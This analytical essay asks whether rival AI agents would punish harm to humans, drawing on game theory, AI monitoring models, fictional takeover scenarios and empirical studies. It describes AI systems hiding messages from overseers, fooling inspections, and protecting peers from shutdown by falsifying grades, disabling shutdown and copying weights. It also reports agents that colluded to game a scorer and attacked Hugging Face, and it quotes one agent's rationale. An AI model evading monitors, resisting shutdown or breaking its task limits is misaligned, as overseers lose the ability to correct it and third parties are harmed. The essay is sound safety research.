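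A could also falsify the evidence. It might control the hospital records in its territory, and it could generate convincing video messages from people who had died. B would do better to collect its own evidence at places and times that A could not predict. If A neglected people in a tenth of its settlements and B visited 30 at random, B would miss all the neglected ones only about 4% of the time. Physical traces such as sewage and food deliveries would also be useful, because faking them for a whole city could take nearly as many resources as feeding it.

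Free movement would be even harder to fake. If people could leave A's territory for B's, those who arrived would bring evidence with them, and a sudden rush to leave would also be evidence. A could silence emigrants by keeping their relatives behind, but B could treat any restriction on families leaving together as a bad sign.

All these methods would give B a more accurate picture of how humans were doing, but they would not reveal whether A was arming somewhere humans never went. To detect that, B would need a measure that would fall if A cheated, such as the share of a region's electricity that reached people's homes, because a large secret project would have to divert some of that power. But then the informative part of the measurement would be the electricity, which B could meter without any humans.

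### Looking at the agents directly

B could also monitor A's computing power directly. Data centres need chips and a lot of electricity, and they give off heat. B could count the chips that A acquired and watch its power lines, which might expose a large project long before anyone in a nearby town fell ill. But this would not reveal what the computers were doing, and A could design weapons on machines that the pact allowed it to have. B would have to examine A's internal workings to learn its purposes.

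Yudkowsky and Soares expect AIs to be able to do this, perhaps by inspecting one another's minds for honesty or, if that proved too hard, by redesigning themselves so that other AIs could see they were trustworthy. They think the effort could be worthwhile because reliable trust would make so many new agreements possible. In their view, humans could not take part because they could neither propose a trustworthy design nor recognise one. If they are right, A and B will be able to check on each other without relying on how humans are doing.

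Game theory offers an idealised version of such inspection. Each player submits a program to act on its behalf, and the programs read one another before choosing what to do. A program equilibrium is a set of programs in which no player would gain by replacing its own while the others kept theirs. It can support cooperation even in a prisoner's dilemma played only once, where ordinary players would defect.

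*Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) describes two programs that achieve this. One cooperates only if its opponent's code is identical to its own, so two copies cooperate, and each would defect if the other player switched to a different program. But it also defects against a harmless opponent whose code differs by a single character.

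The other program searches for a proof, up to some maximum length, that its opponent will cooperate with it, and defects if it finds none. Critch and colleagues showed in 2022 that two copies of this program both find the proof and cooperate if the maximum length is large enough, even though each seems to be waiting for a proof about the other. No opponent can exploit the program, because it cooperates only after proving that the opponent will cooperate too.

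Real agents would rarely see everything, so Duclaux and colleagues also tested partial information. Their programs cooperated when they were confident enough that their opponent deserved it. Each opponent came from a set of eight, and the experiment varied how much of a program's uncertainty about its opponent the available information removed. With a confidence threshold of 80%, every equilibrium was mutual defection when information removed 47% of the uncertainty. At 48%, a fully cooperative equilibrium appeared, and every simulated population reached it. With a 50% threshold, programs needed information that removed only 7% or 14% of the uncertainty, depending on the kind of information, while programs that required certainty needed full transparency.

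If powerful agents behaved similarly, they might rely on indirect signs such as human welfare for a long time, then abandon them quite suddenly when inspection became good enough. This is speculative, because the sharp jump may partly result from the small set of programs and the fixed confidence rule, and Duclaux and colleagues say that much work remains before the theory applies to large neural networks. They hope that mechanistic interpretability, which studies the computations inside a network, will help. AI can already do part of the inspection for small programs. Duclaux and colleagues used an AI system to write some of their proofs about how the programs behave, and software then checked those proofs.

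Guive Assadi doubts that this will carry over to AI agents, because neural networks are "opaque even to themselves" and resemble brains more than formally verifiable software. He grants that sharing weights, the learned numbers that determine how a network behaves, might have some value. But he isn't sure it would give AIs an advantage over humans, who can scan one another's brains. If he is right, AIs might still have to predict one another's behaviour from past actions, and A's treatment of humans would be part of the record B uses.

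However, B might not need to understand A's weights to use them. A commenter on *Commitment and credibility in multipolar AI scenarios* suggests that two networks could exchange code and run copies of each other in invented situations. B could give a copy of A a chance to betray B and see what the copy did. This would work only if the copy could not tell the test from a real opportunity, and a capable agent would have a strong reason to learn to tell them apart.

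The post suggests that AI systems may eventually rebuild themselves to be more transparent if the gains from trust are large enough. It warns that even then, an agent could secretly change something in its surroundings before being inspected. For example, A might hide a weapon and then remove the plan from its mind, so that B finds nothing hostile there. Sickness in a village near the weapon could reveal what the inspection missed, so human welfare might remain a useful check on things outside the agents' minds.

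Researchers have begun to test how well language models read one another's strategies. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) showed models the code of 239 strategies for a repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked them to predict whether each strategy would cooperate for ten rounds with a partner that always cooperated. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88% of the time when the researchers removed comments and revealing class names, and 84% of the time when they replaced every name in the code with a meaningless string.

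In another experiment, agents built on the Kimi K2 model wrote programs to play against each other over ten rounds. Before writing a new program, each agent could see its opponent's previous program and the history of play. First-round programs made the most use of the opponent's code while they ran, and later ones used it much less. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner interpret this as a shift from reading code to responding to observed history. This supports Assadi because the agents relied on past conduct even when code was available, but the support is weak because they had already studied the earlier code between rounds. Some agents were instructed to deceive and wrote programs intended to mislead, but they did not substantially outperform their opponents.

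These are short programs in an ordinary programming language, which are far easier to read than a network's weights, and nobody had written the 239 strategies to fool an inspector. But the models date from 2025, and newer ones would probably do better. If B's inspection of A were right 88% of the time, whether or not A was cheating, a finding of guilt would raise B's estimate of the chance that A is cheating from 5% to about 28%. By comparison, harm to humans would raise it to 61% if the cheat took no precautions and to 7% if it did.

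### How long the role would last

B could use both kinds of evidence. If an inspection had raised its suspicion to 28%, and it then saw the kind of harm that even a careful cheat sometimes causes, its suspicion would rise to about 37%, assuming the two signals were independent. Watching people from a distance takes few resources, so B might well keep doing it.

The signal alone may not give agents enough reason to keep humans alive and prosperous. Humans use land and energy, and agents that valued only the signal would weigh those resources against the ones needed for meters and inspections. They would also need very few people. About 0.75% of the world's population dies each year, so a group of 10,000 would have around 75 deaths a year, usually within about nine of that number. B would easily notice if a breach doubled the death rate. Billions of people would let B watch more places, but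 a few small groups living near the most sensitive sites might provide nearly as much information.

A could also avoid alarming B by explaining itself in advance. It could tell B that it meant to clear a valley of its inhabitants, and invite B to confirm that A was not preparing for war. Suppose the inspection lowered B's suspicion to 0.1%. Even with the original figures, in which cheats take no care to spare humans, seeing the inhabitants killed would then raise B's suspicion only to about 3%, too little to worry B.

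Using human welfare as evidence would therefore protect people only while that evidence was easier to get or more reliable than what the agents could learn by examining one another. The agents would have good reason to improve the alternatives, because an ordinary epidemic could disrupt the peace between them as long as they relied on human welfare.

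## Whether rivals would punish the harm or share the gains

Once B knows that A has harmed humans, A can offer B a share of the gains in return for not punishing it. Suppose A takes all 10 units of wealth that humans hold and offers B half, and punishing A would cost B 6 units. If B punishes A, it loses those 6 units and the 5 it was offered. Under the enforcement condition, *D* > *c* + *b*, B will therefore punish A only if letting the harm pass would cost it more than 11 units.

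That is more than everything humans own, and A could still raise its offer. If *D* were 12, B would turn down 5 units but accept anything above 6, leaving A with nearly 4. A can offer up to 10, so the stolen goods are too little to bribe B only if *D* exceeds 16.

More rivals make bribery more expensive if each can punish A alone. If B and C both have a *D* of 12 and each can punish A alone at a cost of 6, A must pay each of them more than 6, which in total is more than it stole. But if B and C can punish A only by acting together, A needs to bribe just one of them.

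B might also attack A to take the stolen goods for itself. If A offered B only 3, B could spend 6 to take all 10, for a net gain of 4. The humans would get nothing back. B's readiness to fight protects the humans only if A foresees it and leaves them alone, but A would usually do better to rob them and offer B a bigger share.

### Rewards for informing

The writer David Brin has proposed rewarding AIs for exposing one another. In the WIRED article *Give Every AI a Soul—or Else*, he argues that soon only AIs will be quick enough to catch other AIs cheating or lying. Societies have restrained powerful people by making them compete under rules, with lawyers opposing lawyers and companies opposing companies. Brin would do the same with AIs, giving more memory, processing power or physical resources to any AI that exposed another's misconduct. Humans would keep some say in what counted as misconduct,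 and nobody would have to define it fully in advance.

Rivals cannot hold an AI to account if it can make countless copies of itself, so Brin wants each AI to be a distinct individual. Every AI above a certain level of ability would keep what he calls a "soul kernel" in a particular piece of hardware. The AI could work anywhere, but others could query the kernel to check its identity. A weaker AI would need a stronger one to vouch for it. People, firms and other AIs would refuse to deal with any AI that failed the check, and Brin thinks this boycott could spread much faster than legislation.

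In the example, humans could counter A's bribe with a reward. Suppose B has no other reason to act, and informing on A costs it only 1 unit instead of the 6 that punishing would cost. If A offers 5, a reward of more than 6 will persuade B to inform. Humans could pay 7 and keep 3, which is better than losing everything. A could outbid them by offering 9.5, since humans would then have to pay more than 10.5 and they own only 10. But A would keep only half a unit of what it stole, which might not be worth the trouble. Rewards can therefore deter A by raising the bribe it must pay, even if it could still outbid humans.

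B would report A only if it believed that humans could still pay for the report once A's plan was under way. If humans could no longer punish A, B could usefully inform only other agents, and each of them would face the same choice between punishing A and taking a share of the gains. A boycott has the same weakness, because every agent that joins gives up whatever it was earning from A.

Brin answers that AIs may see mutual accountability as in their own interest because it protects them from both chaos and domination by a single power, a motive that resembles the fear of being next. Brin (2026) has since repeated that competition of this kind is the only method that ever tamed human predators, but in his historical cases the public could usually vote, strike or rebel. He admits in the WIRED essay that he does not know whether the proposal would work.

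It also requires a judge who can tell a true accusation from a false one. *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), a fictional scenario by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, includes a contest much like the one Brin wants. The American president orders two rival AIs, Elara-3 and Agent-4, to test each other. Elara-3, which is on the humans' side, correctly concludes that Agent-4 is working against them. But Agent-4 has already removed the worst evidence from its own logs, and it casts suspicion on Elara-3. The human scientists cannot tell which to believe. The government decides that Agent-4 is probably guilty and shuts it down, but a copy has already reached China.

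### A coalition around human interests

Some agents might punish A because they care about humans a little. A reader made this case in a comment on Thane Ruthenis's essay *A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans*. The reader argued that AIs with unrelated selfish goals are at odds with one another as well as with humans, whereas AIs that each share some human values have something in common. Human interests would then be a natural focal point for an alliance. The selfish AIs might ally in response, but only out of necessity.

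The reader compared this to the Second World War, in which the Allies shared some commitment to democracy, while Germany and Japan would probably have fought each other if they had won. Ruthenis replied that many people do hold the simpler view he had attacked, in which humans play wholly selfish AIs off against one another, but granted that the reader's argument was stronger.

The war also offers a counterexample. In August 1939 Germany and the Soviet Union, though bitter ideological enemies, secretly agreed to divide Poland between them. Their partnership lasted less than two years, long enough to destroy the Polish state.

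The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein express a similar hope in a draft about whether one superintelligence or several will shape the future. Like Cappelen and colleagues, they prefer a world of many AIs, some of them aligned, to one that depends on a single AI. They add that even if most of the AIs are not aligned, humans might have some influence as members of a coalition, as small states do in alliances. They also warn that humans could become civilian casualties in a long conflict between AIs.

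A coalition can form only if A's rivals survive A's rise. In the draft's simplest model, the leading AI wins outright if it can prepare an attack before its rival can start and finish building a defence. If A needs 30 days to prepare an attack, and B starts 15 days behind and needs 10 days to build a defence, B is safe with five days to spare. If B starts months behind and A needs only days to prepare, no rival will be left to punish A.

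A coalition of agents that care only slightly is also easy to break. Suppose four agents would each lose 2.5 units if A robbed the humans, and they split the 6-unit cost of punishment equally. Each pays 1.5 units to prevent a loss of 2.5, so each gains 1 unit by acting. But A can pay two of them slightly more than 1 unit each to stay out. The other two would then have to pay 3 units each, more than they would lose to the robbery, so they give up, and A has spent only slightly more than 2 of its 10 units.

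The members could prevent this by agreeing to penalise anyone who took a bribe. They would need to keep that agreement too, but it might be easier to enforce because the members would still be useful to one another.

### Negotiating without the weak

Ruthenis thinks that AIs with nothing in common could still cooperate against humans because they would negotiate with one another much faster and more often than with people. Each exchange lets the powerful adjust the terms in their own favour while the weak are not there to object. The powerful don't need to be loyal to one another to do this, and he gives the examples of oligarchs who hate one another but exploit the same population, and rival colonial powers that enslave the same people.

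He illustrates this with a story about a tribe whose territory attracts two industrial nations that are old enemies. A clever member of the tribe offers to guide one nation to the resources it wants and lead the other into a trap, in return for protection. The offer is reasonable, and the nation that receives it takes it seriously.

Before the next meeting with the tribe, however, the two nations talk to each other many times. The nation with the offer hints at it to gain an advantage in another dispute. Its rival grows suspicious, which makes the trap harder to set and the offer less valuable. Eventually both nations know about the scheme, and the rival makes a better offer, using matters the tribe knows nothing about, such as trade treaties. The nations agree to exploit the tribe together.

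The reader who had proposed the coalition objected that colonial powers had raced and fought one another for territory, with very little cooperation, and that local peoples had taken sides. Ruthenis asked how often the colonised had ended up better off for it. The reader did not claim that they generally had, but said that outcomes varied a great deal. He gave the example of the Cherokees, who did much better than the Pequot or the Susquehannock, partly because of whom they allied with. The United States later removed the Cherokees from their land, so even this relatively good outcome did not last.

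The tribe in Ruthenis's story has local knowledge to sell, so it is better placed than humans without leverage, who would have nothing to open negotiations with. Fast communication could help A and B collude to divide human property, but it could equally help B, C and several others organise a punishment before A had finished. The speed of communication affects how well the agents serve their interests, while *D*, *c* and *b* determine what those interests are. If *D* is large enough, better communication should make humans safer.

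Ruthenis also describes ways for AIs to reach an agreement that no human would see. They might hide messages in ordinary text, or they might need no messages, because very good reasoners would come to think alike and each could work out what the others would decide by considering what it would decide itself. He compares them to two criminals who know each other so well that they invent the same alibi when questioned separately. Humans could not join such an agreement because they and the AIs could not predict each other in this way. He finds this plausible but does not think his argument needs it.

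Another commenter considered most of this unrealistic for software as engineers build it. A system that handles one request and keeps no record of it has no information about who sent the request or whether anyone is watching, and no past dealings to build on. It might assess a hospital treatment and, milliseconds later, the stability of a building. Conspiring would be much harder for such systems.

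This remedy is almost the reverse of Brin's. He wants AIs to have lasting identities so that others can reward and punish them, while the commenter would deny them the continuity they need to make deals. A system with no memory cannot share the proceeds of a theft, but it also has no future to protect and so no selfish reason to punish A. Because it pursues no goals from one task to the next, it is hardly an agent in the relevant sense, so building it would avoid the problem of rival agents rather than solve it.

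### Mergers and jointly built enforcers

Agents that could not trust one another's promises might combine. Ruthenis expects superintelligent AIs to learn to specify their own values precisely, then build a successor whose values are a weighted mixture of theirs. Each would give its resources to the successor, so none would have to keep a promise afterwards. He assumes that humans have not learned to specify their own values this precisely, so they could not check whether the successor served them. One of the AIs could help them, but that would mean sharing the future with humans as well.

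In a less complete merger, the agents would stay separate but jointly design an AI, which some writers call a treaty bot, to hold them all to an agreement. This enforcer could unintentionally weaken the links to human safety. B cares how A treats humans because B might be next, or because the treatment reveals whether A is cheating. If a reliable enforcer stops A from attacking B whatever A does to humans, B has much less to learn or fear from watching, and *D* falls towards zero.

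The scenario *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes such a device. In the darker of its two endings, the United States and China have both built formidable AI-designed weapons by 2029. They negotiate a peace with the help of their AIs, but the real bargain is between the two countries' superintelligences, neither of which shares human goals. That bargain produces a new AI, Consensus-1, whose values are a compromise between theirs. For a while things seem to go well. Then the robot economy runs out of room and spreads into areas where people live, and Consensus-1 kills nearly everyone with biological weapons.

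In the 2026 scenario from the AI Futures Project, the copy of Agent-4 that reaches China joins forces with a Chinese AI that also works against its makers. To keep either from betraying the other, they form something like a corporate merger, with hundreds of thousands of copies of both running throughout the company. They estimate only a 10% chance of seizing the world, so they offer Elara-3 a deal. The Chinese AI will get half of outer space, Agent-4 a quarter, and Elara-3 a quarter to look after on behalf of the United States and its allies. All three then design a version of Consensus-1 to enforce this division in secret, alongside a public arms-control treaty.

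The enforcer has to run on most of the world's AI chips, and the new chips take nearly a year to make. Meanwhile, countries shut down about 90% of their AI computing power so inspectors can see that nobody is cheating. Even at the end, the AIs are not entirely sure they have built their agreement into Consensus-1 correctly.

Humans survive in this version because one of the three negotiators, Elara-3, cares about them. But that concern also weakens the humans' bargaining position. Agent-4 and its partner would probably lose a war, yet they get three-quarters of space because Elara-3 wants to avoid the deaths it would cause. The Chinese government has no negotiator who cares about it, and discovers too late that its own AI has betrayed it.

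Both stories are fiction and depend on what their writers found plausible. In the later one, Elara-3 turns out well partly because the writer is, by his own account, more optimistic about alignment than his colleagues. Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on both, found the later plot a bit too fast and too optimistic, and said he had not previously thought carefully about how two misaligned AIs might cooperate. The contrast is still useful because the enforcer is much the same in each story and only the parties that design it differ. Mohseni makes the same point about law in general, arguing that once humans have no leverage, laws that protect them need an enforcer, and if that enforcer is another AI, the outcome depends on whether it cares about humans.

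Guive Assadi doubts that treaty bots would solve the agents' trust problems. A bot could contain a hidden back door, and parties with less technical skill might be unable to design the bot or inspect it properly. An agent's values may also be too entangled with the rest of its network for anyone to copy them into a successor. Ruthenis answers that humans sometimes cooperate on treaties despite such risks, that superintelligent AIs should do better, and that cryptography might help them verify what they had built.

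If Assadi is right, B will keep worrying about A, and the links will still have some force. But the unequal skill he describes is especially bad for humans. A few strong agents might be able to inspect an enforcer well enough to trust it, while humans and weaker AIs could not. The excluded AIs would then have to decide whether to resist or ask for a share of the gains.

### Weak states between rivals

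Poland's treatment in the late eighteenth century is among the worst examples of how powerful rivals have dealt with a weak neighbour. By 1772 Russia was winning a war against the Ottoman Empire, and Austria feared that Russia would become too strong. Frederick II of Prussia promoted a plan for all three powers to take land from Poland instead of fighting over Russia's gains. Poland lost nearly a third of its territory.

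Prussia later changed sides and in 1790 promised to defend Poland if another power attacked it. The Poles adopted a reforming constitution the next year, and Russia invaded in 1792. Prussia refused to help, and in 1793 it and Russia each took a share of Polish territory. Two years later Prussia, Russia and Austria divided the rest. Prussia was in B's position because it had formally committed to punish the attacker, and it chose to share the gains.

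Belgium did better. In 1839 Britain, France, Austria, Prussia and Russia guaranteed its independence and neutrality. Even so, in 1866 France privately proposed that Prussia help it acquire Belgium in return for French acceptance of a united Germany. Bismarck, the Prussian leader, kept the draft. When war broke out between the two countries in 1870, he had *The Times* of London publish it to turn British opinion against France. Brin hopes for this kind of exposure, though Bismarck waited four years until it suited him. Britain then made treaties with both sides, promising to join the war against whichever invaded Belgium, and neither invaded it.

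On 29 July 1914, Germany offered to take no French territory in Europe if Britain stayed neutral in a war with France. It also promised to respect Belgium's integrity after the war, as long as the Belgians had not opposed Germany. The British foreign secretary, Sir Edward Grey, refused to bargain over Belgium. German troops invaded Belgium on 4 August, and Britain declared war that day.

Here a rival did reject the offer and punish the harm. But Britain also feared a German victory over France and a hostile power on the coast facing England, and two days earlier it had promised to defend the French coast against the German navy. Historians still argue about how much the Belgian guarantee mattered on its own. Britain had much more to fear from the conquest of Belgium than from the partition of Poland, so *D* was far larger in 1914. The guarantee also failed to deter Germany, which occupied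 nearly all of Belgium for four years.

Statistical work avoids the risk of choosing convenient cases. In *State Death in the International System* (2004), the political scientist Tanisha Fazal examined when states cease to exist. She used event history analysis, which follows cases over time to estimate what makes an ending more likely, and controlled for power, alliances and changes after the Second World War. Her research covers the period since 1816. Half the countries on a map of that year have disappeared, according to the publisher's summary of her later book, *State Death*.

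Buffer states, which lie between two rivals, were significantly more likely to die than other states. A state's power was only weakly connected to its survival. Fazal argues that buffer states die because each rival fears the other will conquer them and gain an advantage, and neither can credibly promise to leave them alone. Fazal finds exceptions only in rare cases where something limits the rivals' resources or their incentives to conquer.

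Her explanation differs from Ruthenis's because the rivals need not collude. Distrust alone could lead them to seize human land. Suppose the land is worth 1 unit to A and seizing it would use up 2, leaving A worse off by 1. If B took the land, however, A would lose 8. A then does better to seize it whenever it thinks the chance that B will is greater than one in eight. B can make the same calculation, and each has more reason to hurry once it suspects that the other is making it.

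All the links rely on rivalry to make B respond to what A does, but Fazal's finding suggests that rivalry may be what endangers the weak. A and B may race to take human land if they distrust each other too much, or divide it peacefully if they trust each other completely. Humans would be safest if the agents were wary enough to react to harm but confident enough not to act first, but nothing guarantees they would stay in that range.

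More encouragingly, she finds that conquest and occupation almost stopped eliminating states after 1945, even though weak states and rivalries remained. Knowt's *State Death in the International System*, a set of anonymous study notes on the article, lists three possible reasons: the stable standoff between the superpowers, the rising cost of occupation, and a norm against taking territory. If the norm is responsible, powerful states can uphold a rule that protects weak ones, but if occupation simply became too expensive, the change is little evidence of how humans who cannot resist would fare.

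States are an imperfect model for A, B and humanity. The death of a state is a political event, which *When States Die* (Valeriano and Van Benthuysen, 2012) defines as the formal loss of control over foreign policy. Most Poles lived through the partitions, and Poland became a state again in 1918, but nobody could restore humanity after an extermination. Conquerors also wanted people alive as taxpayers, farmers and soldiers, whereas A may want only the land.

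Another difference is that a buffer state is dangerous to leave alone because it lies between its rivals, whereas human settlements might be far from the agents' frontier, in which case neither agent would need to rush. But AI agents might also be able to merge and to build a machine that enforces a division, which the statesmen who divided Poland could not do. Doing so would reduce the distrust that destroys buffers and make it easier to share the proceeds.

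### When selfish agents spread

So far A and B have been fixed, but developers and AIs themselves may copy, modify and retire AI systems, so the proportion of each kind can change. Mohseni models a population of aligned AIs, which leave humans a share *x* of the resources they control, and misaligned AIs, which leave humans nothing. Both kinds grow in proportion to what they keep, so the misaligned ones spread unless something holds them back.

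What holds them back is monitoring. Let *q* now be the chance that monitors detect a misaligned AI, and σ the fraction of its resources that they remove when they do. For each unit it controls, an aligned AI keeps 1 − *x*, and a misaligned one keeps 1 − σ*q* on average. A few misaligned AIs can therefore spread through an aligned population if

σ*q* < *x*.

To deter offenders, the expected penalty must be at least as large as the share of their resources that aligned AIs give humans. If that share is 10%, and monitors take half the resources of any offender they catch, they have to catch at least a fifth of offenders.

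This becomes harder when the monitors are AIs from the same population. Mohseni assumes that misaligned monitors detect nothing, so if a fraction *z* of the AIs are misaligned, the chance of detection falls to *q*(1 − *z*), where *q* is now the chance when every monitor is aligned. The two kinds grow equally fast when

*z* = 1 − *x*/(σ*q*).

Misaligned AIs die out if their share is below this tipping point and take over if it is above. With *x* = 0.1, σ = 0.5 and *q* = 0.8, the tipping point is 1 − 0.1/0.4, or 75%. At that share, detection has fallen from 80% to 20%, so the expected penalty equals the 10% that aligned AIs give away.

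A tipping point of 75% sounds reassuring, but it is sensitive to the numbers. The table keeps σ at 0.5.

| Share left to humans (*x*) | Detection when all monitors are aligned (*q*) | Tipping point |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 80% | 75% misaligned |
| 10% | 30% | 33% misaligned |
| 30% | 80% | 25% misaligned |
| 10% | 20% | 0% |

More generous AIs are easier to displace, because a selfish rival gains a bigger advantage over them. Worse detection also makes them easier to displace, and Mohseni expects detection to get worse as AIs become better at concealment. He also simulates a transition in which AI capability rises a thousandfold while AIs gradually stop needing humans. If the mix of AIs never changes, average human welfare falls below its pre-AI level three-quarters of the way through. If selfish AIs can spread, this happens sooner, after 68%, 49% or 29% of the transition, depending on how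 fast they spread. These timings depend on the values he chose for the simulation.

He advises drawing monitors from outside the AI population. Humans are the obvious candidates, but they may not be able to keep up with the AIs they watch. The model also includes losses imposed by developers or customers, so a company can provide some of the punishment by retiring its misaligned systems, as long as it can identify them. If developers choose which AIs to copy, the ones that keep the most resources may not be the ones that spread.

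In Mohseni's model, the punisher loses nothing by punishing and nobody offers bribes, which makes the model too optimistic about aligned monitors. But it may be too pessimistic about misaligned AIs, because it assumes that one never reports another. A link is meant to give a misaligned AI a selfish reason to do so.

Extending the model shows how much this would help. Suppose a fraction *m* of misaligned monitors report offenders as reliably as aligned ones do, perhaps because they fear being next or want one of Brin's rewards. Detection then never falls below *mq*, even if every AI is misaligned. With the original numbers, the expected penalty in that case is 0.4 × *m*. If *m* is above a quarter, this exceeds the 10% that aligned AIs give away, so there is no tipping point and the misaligned share shrinks however large it is.

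Self-interested informers could therefore protect humans even if most of them stayed silent. But A would need to bribe only enough of them to bring *m* back below a quarter, and experiments on current models have only begun to address how many would report without a bribe.

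## How present AI agents treat one another's misconduct

Every link needs an agent that sees another do harm and acts against it instead of staying silent or joining in. Today's AI models are not the powerful, independent agents that the theory describes, but researchers have studied how they respond when other models fail, suffer or break rules. In July 2026, several hundred AI models took part in a real attack on a company, and any of them could have objected.

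### Protecting a failing peer

Potter, Crispino, Siu and colleagues (2026), in *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*, gave AI models routine office work that would lead to another AI agent's shutdown if they did it honestly. In one scenario, the model summarised and graded a year of financial results. The results showed steady losses, so company rules called for a C, which would trigger the other agent's shutdown. In another, the model marked 20 of the agent's answers, which were too poor to pass. In others, it managed files on a server that held the agent's weights and was about to close.

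The models could learn from company records how well they had worked with the other agent, summarized as a trust score of 9.5, 5.2 or 2.1 out of 10. Nobody asked the models to protect the other agent, and Dawn Song, who led the research, told Fortune that the prompt did not mention the idea (*AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models*, 2026).

All eight models in the study protected other agents in some way. They gave false marks, disabled the shutdown, obeyed only when they thought humans were watching, or copied the other agent's weights to safety. They did this more often for cooperative peers, at rates of up to 99%, but also for peers they recognised as uncooperative. *Berkeley Study*, a news summary, reports that Google's Gemini 3 Flash had the highest rate, interfering with the shutdown settings 99.7% of the time. Two of Anthropic's models, Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude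 Haiku 4.5, sometimes refused the task openly because they considered the shutdown unethical.

Monitors that behaved like this would be of little use to a link, because they would lower *q*, the chance that anyone learns of the harm. But the other agent in these scenarios had usually done nothing worse than poor work. The closest example of misconduct in the study was a set of supposedly "harmful" outputs, which were actually harmless text about the colour red. A model that hides another agent's bad accounts might still report an agent that was hurting people.

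The exact rates are also uncertain. *Peer Preservation in LLMs*, by a team from the Second Look Fellowship, reports an attempt to replicate the main results with five of the models. The team confirmed that models favour their peers, and generally do so more when trust is high, but did not confirm the size of the effect. Its figures for GPT-5.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 were within 10 percentage points of the originals. The results for Gemini 3 Flash, which produced the most striking figure, have been the hardest to reproduce. The team's figures for that model differed from the originals by more than 20 points, and Potter and colleagues also got values different from their published ones when they reran it with an unchanged set-up.

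The replication team tested whether more capable models protect their peers less. In the Qwen3.5 family, which ranges from 2 billion to 397 billion parameters, protection tended to decline with size, though not at every step. This may be because larger models are better at recognising tests, in which case the decline would be weak evidence of how they behave elsewhere. More reasoning made Gemini 3 Flash protect its peers more, but made GPT-5.2 and Kimi K2.5 protect them less. In 99% of the Kimi K2.5 transcripts that contained misbehaviour, the model noticed that it was going against its instructions and gave a reason for doing so, which indicates that it was not simply confused.

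The team then replaced the AI peer with a human employee who would be fired after a bad mark. Across four models, the human got about as much protection as the AI had. This is evidence against a special loyalty among AIs. Duke University's *I'm Sorry Hal, I Can't Say That* (2026) lists two possible explanations. Models may have absorbed human ideas about loyalty from their training text, or training against causing harm may have made them reluctant to harm a colleague.

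If the second explanation is right, it is both good and bad for links. An agent that dislikes harming anyone is less likely to attack humans, but it may also be slow to punish an agent that does, because punishment is itself a harm.

### Comforting the victim without reporting the offender

In *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems*, Cassel, Azarbal and Soligo (2026) studied whether models consider each other's interests. They define welfare regard as a disposition to consider, for others' own sake, how one's actions might benefit or harm them. They could observe only behaviour consistent with this disposition, because a model may help another for other reasons. They tested Kimi K3, Grok 4.3, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 in seven settings.

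One setting is fairly close to that of an agent that sees a third party mistreated. The model managed an AI agent that was writing code, and an automated reviewer left hostile and demeaning comments on that agent's work. The model could comfort the agent, file a complaint about the reviewer, or do neither. Claude, Gemini and GPT together comforted the agent in 43% of trials, but no model filed a complaint in more than 10%.

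In the enforcement condition, reporting was easy and nobody offered the managers anything to keep quiet, so *c* and *b* were both close to zero. Most managers still did not act. But *D* was also close to zero, because rude comments about a subordinate did not threaten the manager. The offence was minor too, and the results might have been very different if the reviewer had been deleting the subordinate's work.

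Models that expressed sympathy were not always the ones that intervened. Grok almost never comforted its subordinates, but it was the most likely to step in for a distressed agent when its job was to monitor a conversation. It was also the most willing to give up its place in a queue so that another agent could use a shared computer. It is therefore risky to use an agent's expressions of sympathy to predict whether it would punish harm. Whether the agent has been assigned to watch for trouble may matter more.

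The queue also produced some real misconduct. When a model refused to give up its place, the other agent occasionally tried to deceive it. In one case, a Gemini agent posed as the computer system and told a Kimi agent that the exercise was over and that it should cancel its jobs. The models generally recognised such tricks and refused to comply. But they had a selfish reason to refuse, since complying would have lost them their own jobs, whereas B would have to respond when someone else was the victim.

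Models also treated one another differently depending on who made them. Claude and Gemini showed more regard for models of their own family, while Grok showed less. On average, a model's treatment of its own family and of other families differed by up to 13 percentage points. Within a single setting, one model's regard for different recipients varied by as much as 75 points. If this bias extends to punishment, which the experiment did not measure, agents from rival developers would monitor one another better than copies of the same model would. Linking human safety to agents' security interests also assumes that the agents are rivals.

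Cassel and colleagues take seriously the danger that AI agents which care for one another will cover up one another's misconduct, since some safety methods rely on one model to check another. However, they state that nobody has established an empirical connection between concern for other agents' welfare and such collusion in current models.

### The attack on Hugging Face

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) provides the fullest evidence about serious misconduct. Two staff members from METR, which evaluates AI systems, worked with a Redwood Research researcher at OpenAI's offices to find out what had happened in July.

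OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test in which each agent must break into a program through one particular weakness. An estimated 30% to 40% of the programs cannot be broken into this way. OpenAI meant to keep the agents apart, but some found a way to leave messages for one another, and about 1,200 eventually used this message board. They wrongly believed that an automated scorer would check how they had obtained their answers, so they worked together on ways to fool it. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, mostly hoping to learn how the scorer worked.

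Many knew that the attack was outside their task. One noted this and then reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

Most of the roughly 500 agents that used the board but did not attack probably never had to decide whether to join. METR counted 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, and more than 90% of them soon joined it, so at most 53 of the 500 came from this group. Agents that arrived during the attack also joined quickly, so many of the others had probably stopped running before it started or arrived after it had died down.

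METR describes one agent that recognised the attack as malicious and decided not to take part. Others ruled out only certain actions. An agent with a stolen key avoided using it to delete or restart Hugging Face's machines, but continued the attack. Another asked the board whether it could email the owner of a private dataset to request access. A fellow agent, which had itself found the stolen credentials and the first way into Hugging Face's systems, vetoed the email as an attempt to manipulate a real person, and the agent that had asked obeyed.

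None of the agents told a human about the misconduct. METR searched about 1,300 transcripts and found only three to six in which an agent considered doing so. Some thought reporting was not their job, and some saw no way to report but did not look for one. Others treated the message board as the proper authority and raised their concerns there. Even if all six had been willing to report, they would be less than 0.5% of the transcripts, far below the quarter of selfish monitors needed to protect humans in the earlier example. But this is a poor estimate of how many would report if they had an easy way to do it.

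### Rules for the group, but not for outsiders

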